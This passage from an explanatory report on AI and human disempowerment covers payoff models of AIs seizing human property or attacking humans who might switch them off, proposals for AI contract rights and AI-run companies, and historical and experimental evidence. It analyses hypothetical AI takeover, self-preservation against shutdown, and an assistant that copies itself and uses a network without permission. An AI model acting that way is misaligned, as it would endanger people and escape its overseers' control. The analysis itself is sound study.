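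10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 10 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90.

Trade with humans is worth 90 to the AIs and seizure is worth 80, so they do better by leaving human property alone. If human goods and services become less useful and trade falls to 5 a period, its total value drops to 45 and seizure becomes the better option. But seizure might also damage the AIs' own legal order, because lenders and partners would stop trusting them. If they lost 50 this way, seizure would gain them only 30, less than the 45 from trade, so they would respect human property again.

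| Situation | Net gain from seizure | Value of future trade | Do AIs respect human property? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade brings 10 a period | 80 | 90 | Yes |
| Trade brings 5 a period | 80 | 45 | No |
| Trade brings 5, and seizure damages the AIs' own legal order by 50 | 30 | 45 | Yes |
| The same damage, but humans have nothing to trade | 30 | 0 | No |

The last row is closest to the retirement that Hanson describes. Once humans have nothing left to offer, the damage to the legal order alone would have to exceed the whole gain from seizure, which is 80, to deter it. Hanson in effect assumes that this damage would be large. Mowshowitz thinks it could be close to zero, because AIs could make an exception for humans, and he doubts that human work would be worth anything to them. Thompson's second point also suggests less damage, since a change that most people have come to accept does little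 to reduce anyone's trust in the law.

Caplan's objection doesn't depend on any one number. The AIs would make this calculation repeatedly, and humans would lose everything the first time it came out against them. Lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.88 also makes the original deal fail, because trade at 10 a period is then worth only 73. So AIs that expected to be replaced or retrained soon would have less reason to keep their bargains.

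The 80 would also change. It grows as humans own more, so wealth they cannot defend makes them a better target. It shrinks if seizure would be expensive, for example because humans could destroy some of the property first.

### Giving AIs the right to make contracts

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that governments should keep the gains from trade high by letting advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They propose this to protect humans, whether or not AIs can suffer. They point out that corporations, which also aren't human and also pursue their own goals, already have these rights.

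They consider AIs that have goals nobody intended and are strong enough to threaten humans, but not strong enough to win easily. Humans would want to switch such an AI off, since it uses resources for things they don't want. The AI would know this. In their model, the two sides face these payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
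| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side attacks, a side gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. If the other side doesn't attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

Some obvious remedies would not work. Threatening to punish the AI is no deterrent if it already expects humans to destroy it. Humans would have to give something up each time they honoured a legal right not to be switched off, so the AI would doubt that they would honour it. A peace treaty would also fail, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it and perhaps no one left to sue.

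Ordinary contracts are small enough for a court to enforce. An AI could agree to invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and either side could sue if the other cheated. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side, while a surprise attack is worth 5,000 but ends future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it would have from attacking.

This total counts distant gains the same as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discounting is very light. An endless series of trades worth 3 each totals 3 / (1 − d), where d is the discount factor. This exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade every day, an AI could discount the future by about 20% a year and still prefer peace. If they trade once a year, it could discount by no more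 than 0.06%. The proposal therefore works better with frequent, valuable trade than with occasional trades, such as for a vaccine.

Trade also doesn't remove the danger of mutual fear. An AI that is sure humans will attack still does better by attacking first. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will, attacking is worth 3,000 to it on average (half of 1,000 plus half of 5,000), while trading is worth half of whatever trade brings. Trade would have to bring more than 6,000, which would take over 2,000 rounds without discounting, for trading to be worth more than attacking. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that both outcomes are stable, but expect the large gains from trade to make peace the natural choice.

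They cite evidence that trade reduces conflict among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less violence between the two groups, and Israelis who were randomly given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but they concern people who could go on being useful to one another. Whether humans and AIs could do the same is the part of the argument most in doubt.

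### Would humans have anything to sell?

Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to eventually become better than humans at every task, but argue that trade could continue even then. They give the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, faster than her accountant, Betty, who takes an hour and charges $300. But that half hour would cost Alice $500 in lost fees, so she hires Betty. Economists say Betty has a "comparative advantage" in tax returns, because she gives up less to do them.

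If an AI's main goal were to discover prime numbers and it were short of computer chips, it could pay humans to maintain its servers instead of using chips to steer a repair robot. Humans don't need chips to live, so employing them would leave more chips for finding primes. But if the AI were short of energy, it would do the repairs itself with less power than humans consume, and it would have a reason to take all the power for itself. Whether humans stayed useful would depend on which resource was scarce, and AIs might be able to change that by building more chips or power stations.

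Comparative advantage also guarantees only that humans could earn something, which might not be enough to live on. Paul Crowley, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asks why anyone would employ him if a machine did his job better and faster for less than he spends on food. If AI companies could keep making chips cheaply, the value of a human repairer's time might fall below the cost of her food.

Even profitable trade might protect only some people. An AI that bought computing time and land from people would have a reason to keep them alive and willing to trade. It would have no such reason to protect someone who owned nothing and had no skill it needed, though a general war would also endanger its suppliers.

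### The risk of making AIs richer

AIs that could own property could save money and eventually buy weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights might turn a moderately powerful AI into an unbeatable one, so they would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve their own abilities without human oversight. They might also have to report how they used computing power. Because AIs would own property, a court could punish one that broke these rules by taking its money. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the right to privacy and the right to copy themselves freely. They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote.

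They conclude that rights, where they make any difference, are much more likely to reduce the risk of conflict than to increase it. This follows partly from their model, in which a moderately powerful AI without rights is practically certain to attack, so rights can't make an attack any more likely. But if such an AI would have obeyed its developers anyway, giving it property would only make it richer and harder to control. The case for AI contract rights is therefore strongest if developers fail to give AIs the goals they intended. Mowshowitz adds that AIs with property rights would end up with all the capital even if they respected human property, which is the dilution Millidge describes.

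### Companies that AIs run and humans own

A later proposal, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), would give AIs some of these powers but keep humans as the owners. It begins with an example in which a man accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' AIs. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and no company recognises the one that approved the connection. The man could not have prevented it, and a court would not know which AI to blame.

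One proposal is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Like an ordinary company, an A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. AIs would manage it, but its human owners would have to put their names on a public record. Each A-corp would have a secret digital key, and only an action signed with that key, or with a more limited pass derived from it, would count as the company's.

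Such passes could prevent disputes like the one over the $30,000 printer. If the woman's agent had a pass for purchases up to $500, and a public registry listed that limit, the shop's software would check it in a fraction of a second and refuse the sale. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require AI agents to act through A-corps, and require businesses to check that they do. If the system were voluntary, criminals would avoid it, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven van would have had no chance to check whether the AI was part of it.

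Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to give AIs a reason to behave well. An AI needs computing power and money to pursue almost any goal, and would hold both through its A-corp. Managers who shared power with careless or disloyal AIs would lose those assets to lawsuits or theft, so the A-corps that survive should be the ones that control their own AIs.

How much this would help an injured person depends on who pays. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they put in. If an A-corp with $5,000 in the bank did $200,000 worth of damage, the victim might recover only $5,000. Courts can already make owners pay more in some cases, such as when the owners deliberately left a company without enough money to cover its risks. Arbel and colleagues are willing to drop limited liability if experience shows that it protects owners too much. Another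 solution would be to require insurance, as most countries do for drivers.

Human ownership also weakens an AI's incentive to keep the peace. An owner could take all the A-corp's assets as dividends and close it, so an AI with its own goals could not count on keeping anything it earned. Arbel and colleagues suggest that sensible owners might pay their AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the assets as they liked. But the owner would decide whether to do this, whereas Salib and Goldstein's original proposal would let the AI go to court.

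In response to the objection that A-corps would speed up gradual disempowerment, they argue that the profits from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments can tax A-corps and redistribute the proceeds. They also expect humans to keep the power to vote and regulate. This assumes that votes would still have influence, which Kulveit and colleagues raise as an open question. Still, a register of AI-run companies and their human owners would make it much easier for a willing government to find the assets it wanted to tax.

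### Who can enforce a promise to everyone?

People without assets would depend on promises that were not made to them individually. One example is the "windfall clause", which the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed in 2020. An AI company would commit in advance to giving away a large part of its profits if they ever became enormous, for example by passing 1% of world output (more than $1 trillion a year). A company might agree because the promise costs it almost nothing today and would probably never fall due.

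If the promise to give money away does fall due, a company with a trillion dollars of profit would have a strong reason to argue that it was never binding. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, courts often refuse to enforce such a promise unless the giver received something in return or somebody reasonably relied on it. The clause would therefore have to be a proper contract with a named partner, such as a charity, that could sue. The partner would need enough money to fight one of the richest companies in history, and directors whom the company could not win over.

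Ordinary people could not sue in its place, because they would lack standing. A US federal court hears a claim only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete, personal injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A bus driver who had hoped for a share of the windfall could show only a disappointment she shared with everyone else. The rule is sensible, because without it anyone could sue any company over any public statement. But the more people a promise is meant to benefit, the harder it can be to find one who is allowed to enforce it.

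OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is the most important real case. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In 2019 it added a business with a cap on investors' returns, which worked much like a windfall clause. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. If one of them invested $10 million and it grew to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

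In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement. It turned the business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and removed the cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more if the company's value rose very steeply. This gave the foundation a clear claim to a large sum, but it might receive less than before in the extreme case the cap was designed for.

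The public had no vote on this change and no right to challenge it in court. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had a say because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. They agreed not to oppose the restructuring if OpenAI accepted several conditions. The foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the directors have to consider the mission and not the shareholders' profits. OpenAI also has to tell both attorneys general in advance about major changes to how it is governed.

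Those officials can act if OpenAI breaks the conditions. Some shareholders can too, since Delaware lets the owners of at least 2% of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for neglecting its public purpose. When OpenAI restructured, 2% of it was worth about $10 billion. For companies listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of shares is enough.

Elon Musk sued as a donor. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and he claimed that its leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose of his gifts and enriched themselves. A donor has a more personal complaint than a member of the public, but states differ in how far they let donors enforce the purpose of their gifts. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine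 jurors would have had to advise whether OpenAI's founders had misused Musk's donations and broken promises to him.

The jurors never reached Elon Musk's allegations that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026 they took less than two hours to answer the first question on the verdict form, finding that Musk had sued too late, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He had sued in 2024, four years after his last contribution, and Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the time limit as three years. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that she said substantial evidence supported the verdict. Musk's lawyer reserved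 the right to appeal.

The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to the public. The jury also did not reach the claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI do so, or OpenAI's defence, described in Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, that Musk had himself behaved improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival. Time limits are useful because memories fade and companies need to know where they stand, but they fit promises about AI poorly. A company may make such a promise decades before it matters and abandon it in small steps, none of which is obviously the moment to sue.

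Musk could pay for a three-week trial and still did not get a ruling on his main complaint. Most people's best chance of enforcing OpenAI's commitments is through the two attorneys general. OpenAI promised to benefit all of humanity, but these officials are elected only by voters in their own states, which have about 40 million people between them.

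## Historical evidence on economic usefulness and political voice

Elected officials have a reason to protect people who can vote them out. Kulveit and colleagues expect that reason to weaken once nobody needs those people's work. History can help test this claim, which can mean two things. People might have a voice because others need their labour, taxes or military service, or because they can cause trouble. Usually both are true, as in a strike. But farm labourers in southern England around 1830 could still cause trouble by burning haystacks, even as machines were taking over their winter work.

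### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Labourers threshed grain by hand to loosen it from its husk, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and women and boys could run it. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began to riot. More than 3,000 riots followed across 45 counties. Rioters smashed machines, set fires and extorted money, and farmers received threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing".

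In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused riots. They located the machines by searching 118,758 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning them and by using farming surveys from the period, then compared the results with a catalogue of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without.

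That gap could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already restless. To address this, Caprettini and Voth used soil type to estimate the effect of machines on riots. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on light soils. Soil should have affected where farmers bought machines but not, by itself, where people rioted, and before 1830 unrest was no more common on light soils than on heavy ones. Among otherwise similar parishes, those with only heavy soil had on average 0.033 fewer recorded machines and 0.214 fewer riots than those with no heavy soil. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 6.5 riots per machine.

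This estimate is too large to take literally. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements. If the records miss machines at that rate everywhere, each machine caused about 0.7 riots on average. The method would also fail if wheat farming provoked riots in 1830 for some other reason, such as the way wheat farmers hired workers.

The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in those nearby. Caprettini and Voth treat this as suggestive, but it makes sense, since a labourer near a town could look for a job there instead of rioting. In a fully automated economy, displaced workers would have no other jobs to look for.

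The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. An earlier working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that affected areas adopted new technology and filed patents more slowly for decades afterwards, but the 2020 article does not repeat this claim. If true, it would mean the rioters had influenced the economy's direction to some extent.

### Did the riots widen the vote?

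At most 3% of English people could vote in 1830, and most of the growing industrial cities had no seats in Parliament. The Whig party wanted to give seats to those cities and votes to more property owners. Its reform bill passed a crucial vote in the House of Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. The government then called and won an election that was in effect a referendum on the bill. The bill became the Great Reform Act of 1832.

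*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tests whether the riots affected that election. For each of the 244 English constituencies, it compares the number of riots within 10 km with the share of seats that went to reformers, allowing for earlier results. Each extra riot raised the reformers' share by 0.47 percentage points. The same riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them. Riots 50 to 75 km away made no clear difference, so voters apparently reacted to what they saw near home.

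On this estimate, the riots raised the reformers' average share from 42.9% to 48.1%, while the actual share rose to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck call this about half of the increase, though 5.2 points out of 13.7 is 38%. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large. They conclude that the reformers would not have won a majority without the riots, but that conclusion depends on the larger estimates, because subtracting 5.2 points from 56.6% would still leave reformers with just over half of the English seats.

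The election was also only one of five points at which the bill could have failed. Aidt and Franck find in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* that petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more than violence to the one-vote victory in March. Violence in towns had some influence on members of Parliament, but rural riots had none. Another of their papers, *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise* (2013), suggests that the threat may have persuaded reluctant Whigs but hardened opposition from the rival Tories. They think Parliament would certainly have reformed itself eventually, "but not in 1832".

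The rioters, whom machines were replacing, may have helped to change the constitution, but they did not get the vote. The act raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the new voters were mainly property owners and better-off tenants.

### Why an elite might give votes instead of money

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that when an elite fears revolution, paying the poor while keeping power often fails because the poor expect the payments to stop once the threat passes. Giving them the vote is a more believable promise because it lets them set taxes themselves in later years.

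An invented example shows how their model works. Suppose a democracy would pay the poor 10 a year, and the poor value each year's payment at 0.9 times the previous one. The vote is then worth 100 to them. Suppose also that a revolution this year would be worth 60. An elite that keeps power will pay only in years when a revolution is possible, and the chance of that in any later year is q. Its promise is worth

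10 + 90q,

which is this year's payment plus the expected value of later ones. If q is 0.1, the promise is worth 19, so the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If q is 0.7, it is worth 73, and the elite can keep power by paying.

A constant threat of revolution therefore makes the elite less likely to extend the vote than a rare one does. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state. If there is no threat of revolution now and no chance of one later, the elite has no reason to offer money or votes.

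Acemoglu and Robinson think the threat of revolution was the main reason for giving poorer people the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. But the British reform of 1832 fits their model badly. In that model, extending the vote has no value as a promise unless the poor become the majority of voters, which was far from true in 1832. Income inequality in England and Wales also kept rising, from a Gini coefficient of 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, and fell only after later reforms. Aidt and Franck offer a modified version, in which the act satisfied discontented middle- and upper-class people who might otherwise have led the poor in a revolution. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, they and other colleagues report similar effects of revolutionary threats elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

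### Votes for taxpayers and police for rioters

Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, explain the act differently. English property owners had long refused to pay for professional police because they feared the king would use them against Parliament. The Whigs first gave Parliament control of civilian spending, then reduced the influence of the king and his allies over elections by giving taxpayers the vote. Taxpayers could now trust the state with a police force, and towns began to set up police forces in 1836. The act even took the vote from poor people who lived outside the towns where they had been entitled to vote.

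Cox and colleagues tested this on towns that had no professional police before 1836. Towns with at least one Swing rioter caught within 10 km spent about 35% more per person on their first police forces. This result is only marginally significant, and there is no earlier trend to compare because every town had previously spent nothing. The riots may also have happened in places that later had more crime for other reasons.

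Investors' behaviour could help show how seriously people took the danger of revolution. In *Suffrage Reform and Financial Volatility* (2022), Cox and Saiegh argue that British government bond prices moved in response to revolutions abroad and unstable governments, rather than fear that the British regime would fall. Dasgupta and Ziblatt had earlier interpreted a rise in bond yields before suffrage reform, and a fall after it, as evidence of that fear.

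The two explanations can both be partly true, since some voters may have feared revolution while others wanted police. But if Acemoglu and Robinson are right, people whom nobody needs can still gain a voice by being dangerous, whereas in Cox and colleagues' account, the state gave a voice to people whose money it needed and used that money to control the rest.

### Oil and democracy

A government with enough oil income has less need of its citizens' taxes, so rentier states can be used to test whether people have less political voice when their government depends on them less. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exporters were less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), and Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014).

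| Study | Data and method | Main result | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross | 113 states, 1971–1997. Relates democracy to oil exports as a share of GDP five years earlier, allowing for income, religion and past democracy | Exports at the level of Nigeria or Kuwait lower a country's score by about 1.5 points on a 10-point scale | Whether oil states already differed in ways he did not measure |
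| Haber and Menaldo | Up to 168 countries, with some data from 1800. Follows each country as its resource income changes | More resource income does not bring more authoritarian rule, and sometimes brings less | Whether a long-run average hides a recent change |
| Andersen and Ross | Haber and Menaldo's data, with separate estimates for different periods | Little effect before the 1970s, but since about 1980 oil has made transitions to democracy less likely | Whether a change in who received the oil money explains the difference |

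Andersen and Ross think the effect appeared late because foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised their oil industries in the 1970s. If so, the effect depends on whether the money reaches the government. This complicates plans to tax AI companies, because a government that collected the tax successfully would also be the one most able to ignore its citizens.

Researchers still disagree about whether oil dependence hinders democracy. Menaldo's later book, *The Institutions Curse* (2016), argues that weak governments turn to oil because they cannot collect other taxes, so weak institutions may explain both the oil dependence and the lack of democracy. It is also unclear how oil would protect a dictator. Ross found some support for three mechanisms: governments use low taxes and generous spending to reduce demands for a say in government, they pay for larger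 security forces, and their citizens are slower to move into jobs that help people organise. Only the first closely matches the argument that people lose their political voice when the state no longer needs their taxes.

Most of this evidence is about whether dictatorships become democracies, not whether democracies collapse. Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. A country that already has competitive elections may likewise be able to rely on AI revenue and stay democratic.

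People can also lose their political voice without becoming poor. Irwin and colleagues use rentier states as a warning about AI, and write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries where the state provides citizens with free schooling, healthcare and many jobs. Their citizens' position is closer to relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say in who governs. Kuwait's citizens had more say through an elected parliament, until the emir dissolved it in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

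### How much influence ordinary voters have today

Ordinary people may have little influence even while the economy needs them. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to US policy, asked between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government made each change within four years and compared the outcomes with the views of people on middle incomes, people at the 90th percentile of income, and major interest groups.

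Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well when considered alone. Once they also accounted for affluent people and interest groups, the estimated effect of middle-income views fell to almost nothing (0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups). The government adopted about 18% of the policy changes that a fifth of affluent people supported, and 45% of those that four-fifths supported.

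However, middle-income and affluent people mostly want the same things, which makes their effects hard to separate. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. So middle-income Americans lose much less often than the original result might suggest. Gilens replies that getting what you want is different from having influence, because people without influence can still get what they want when those with influence want the same thing.

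Neither study tests whether usefulness gives people a voice, because the economy needed human workers throughout the period. They do show that being needed does not guarantee an equal say. They also point to a danger if income shifts from wages to capital. Someone at the 90th income percentile is usually a well-paid employee, such as an engineer, and shares many interests with a bus driver. If the affluent lived mainly on dividends from AI companies, the two groups might disagree much more often, for example about taxing those companies. When they did, middle-income people would have to rely on their own influence.

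### People who are paid without working

Trammell and Ho offer the main counterexample to the idea that governments neglect people they don't need. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people who are old, disabled or destitute. According to the OECD, its member countries spend an average of about 8% of GDP on public pensions and roughly another 2% on sickness and disability benefits. Trammell and Ho suggest that such payments could continue indefinitely if rich people made one another keep paying tax. A millionaire who evades tax today faces punishment by courts that other taxpayers fund. Those taxpayers would keep funding the courts because any one of them who stopped would face the same punishment.

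Pensioners are a special case, though, because most of them used to work. Franklin Roosevelt wanted workers to pay into the US Social Security system so that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it. But in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court ruled against Ephram Nestor, who had paid in for 19 years and lost his pension when the government deported him for having been a Communist. The court held that workers have no property right to future benefits. Congress can therefore cut pensions, and their protection is mostly political.

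Americans without a record of work have had less protection. In 1996 Congress put time limits and work requirements on cash aid for poor families. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities calculates that 68 of every 100 poor families with children received this aid in 1996 and 21 in 2020. Tax credits for low-paid parents grew over the same period, so Congress still helped poor families, but increasingly on condition that they worked.

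Family ties and self-interest probably help pensioners too, because many workers have elderly parents and most expect to grow old themselves. Disabled people probably benefit in the same way, because anyone can become disabled or have a disabled child. It is hard to measure how much this matters, but it would explain why working voters rarely treat pensioners as a rival group.

The evidence on votes is mixed. Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security helped make older Americans unusually active voters, and that those on low incomes were especially active in defending it. In her account, the payments gave people a reason and the free time to organise. But Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2004), in *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies spent no more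 on pensions than similar non-democracies. If so, receiving a pension is poor evidence of having a political voice.

Trammell and Ho's example rules out the strongest version of the argument, in which states abandon everyone whose labour they don't need. But the example is better evidence that people can keep an income without working than that they can keep political influence. American pensioners seem to have both, but they are a minority in a country where most adults still work, and many of those workers are their children.

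### If soldiers and officials are replaceable too

In all of these cases, the government still needed some people. Even the richest oil states need soldiers, police and clerks, though some recruit them abroad. The Swing riots spread partly because England had so few people to stop them. Cox and colleagues note that in 1827 the government had cut its part-time cavalry by 21,332 men, leaving 8,351. Machines that could guard every farm would have made the riots much less frightening. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, such machines would have pushed the chance of a successful revolution towards zero.

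The Arab uprisings of 2011 suggest that rulers can suppress protests more easily when their soldiers have few ties to the protesters. Egypt's army announced that it would not use force against the crowds, and the president resigned 11 days later. Bahrain's monarchy, whose security forces included many foreign recruits, received troops from Saudi Arabia and crushed the protests. Two countries cannot prove much, and Bahrain's forces also differed in religion from most of the protesters, but machines would have even fewer ties to a crowd than foreign recruits do.

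People in established democracies start from a better position because they already have the vote, and somebody would have to take it away. Acemoglu and Robinson assume this cannot happen because it is difficult to exclude people once they have voting rights and political parties. That assumption is less safe if machines replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse to help remove those rights. Pensioners would lose some protection too, because the owners of an automated economy might never expect to live on a state income.

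The outlook is worse for people who do not yet have a vote that counts. They would have to win one from a government that did not need their work and had little reason to fear them. Most English farm labourers did not get the vote until 1884, more than fifty years after the riots, even though farms still needed them at harvest time.

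## Experiments and usage data on people who act through AI

The labourers of 1830 argued and bargained for themselves, but many people now let AI systems do some of this for them. Researchers can study these people directly instead of relying on historical comparisons. Such studies can show whether people who act through AI get what they want, know what they are getting and keep their own opinions. They cannot show whether a government would listen to people it did not need, because the participants still live in an economy that needs human work.

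### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long second-hand market in December 2025 in which AI agents traded for 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each volunteer got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system without checking back with the volunteers. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for goods that included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. The volunteers met afterwards to hand over the goods.

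Anthropic ran three parallel copies of this market purely for research. In the real market and one copy, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two copies, each volunteer had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Because the assignment was random, differences in results between the two groups should reflect the models rather than the people.

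The last column of this table gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were really equally good.

| Measure | Advantage of the stronger model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | 0.1% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Chance that an item sells | 7 percentage points higher | 6% |
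| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 38% |

The average volunteer took part in about five deals in the real market, so two more is a large difference. The price gaps are about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and competing bidders pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35.

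Nobody knows how large these gaps would be outside an office. The buyer's disadvantage was about 12% of the $20 average price, which would come to about $1,200 on $10,000 of a household's yearly spending. But most shops don't haggle, and competition between them leaves an agent less room to lose money.

Telling an agent to bargain harder made no clear difference. Some volunteers asked for a friendly approach, while one wanted his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices in their interviews. Buyers who asked for it did not pay less. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's instructions do affect how well their agents perform. If Anthropic's result holds more widely, someone with a weak agent could not make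 up for it by giving tougher orders and would need a stronger agent.

The volunteers also gave up the chance to correct mistakes. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It could not ask him first, and a real shop could probably have held him to the purchase under the rules on automated contracts.

### Did people notice that they had a worse agent?

After the trading, volunteers rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, both close to the midpoint of 4. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* goes further, saying they "had no idea they were losing out".

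The evidence does not support a claim that strong. Volunteers also ranked their results from all four markets, without knowing which market was real or how the markets differed. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. If they had all chosen by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 35% of the time.

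But a real preference could easily have produced the same split. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer the same model for the result to pass the usual statistical test. Even if 61% of all users preferred their Opus results, a sample of 28 would include at least 20 of them only about one time in six. Many people may therefore have noticed the difference a little.

The fairness averages may also fail to show Haiku's bad deals. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 meant unfair to the seller, low scores for purchases on which Haiku overpaid would have offset high scores for sales on which it accepted too little.

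Still, the volunteers had far more information than an ordinary customer would, because they saw four sets of results side by side. A woman whose agent sold her ruby for $35 would normally see only the $35. Like a tenant who doesn't know that software set her rent, she would not know of any reason to complain. To contest the deal, she would first need a way to find out what other agents were getting for similar rubies.

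The volunteers worked for an AI company, traded with colleagues and started with money from their employer. Nobody lost real money because of a weaker agent, since the market with real payments used only Opus. Anthropic sells both models and charges more for Opus, so it has a commercial interest in finding that a better model gets better deals. Random assignment makes the comparison between the models fairly trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the results apply to people outside Anthropic.

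### Larger markets without people

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with AI agents acting for all of them. Most of the team worked at Microsoft. They invented the customers and the businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another. Each customer wanted particular items and features, and the researchers scored each purchase as

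benefit = value of a complete match − price paid.

The value was twice the usual price of the items, and it fell to zero if anything the customer wanted was missing. Suppose a customer wanted a dish that usually costs $11, in a restaurant with outdoor seating, and her agent paid $10. She would gain $12 if the restaurant had outdoor seating and lose $10 if it didn't.

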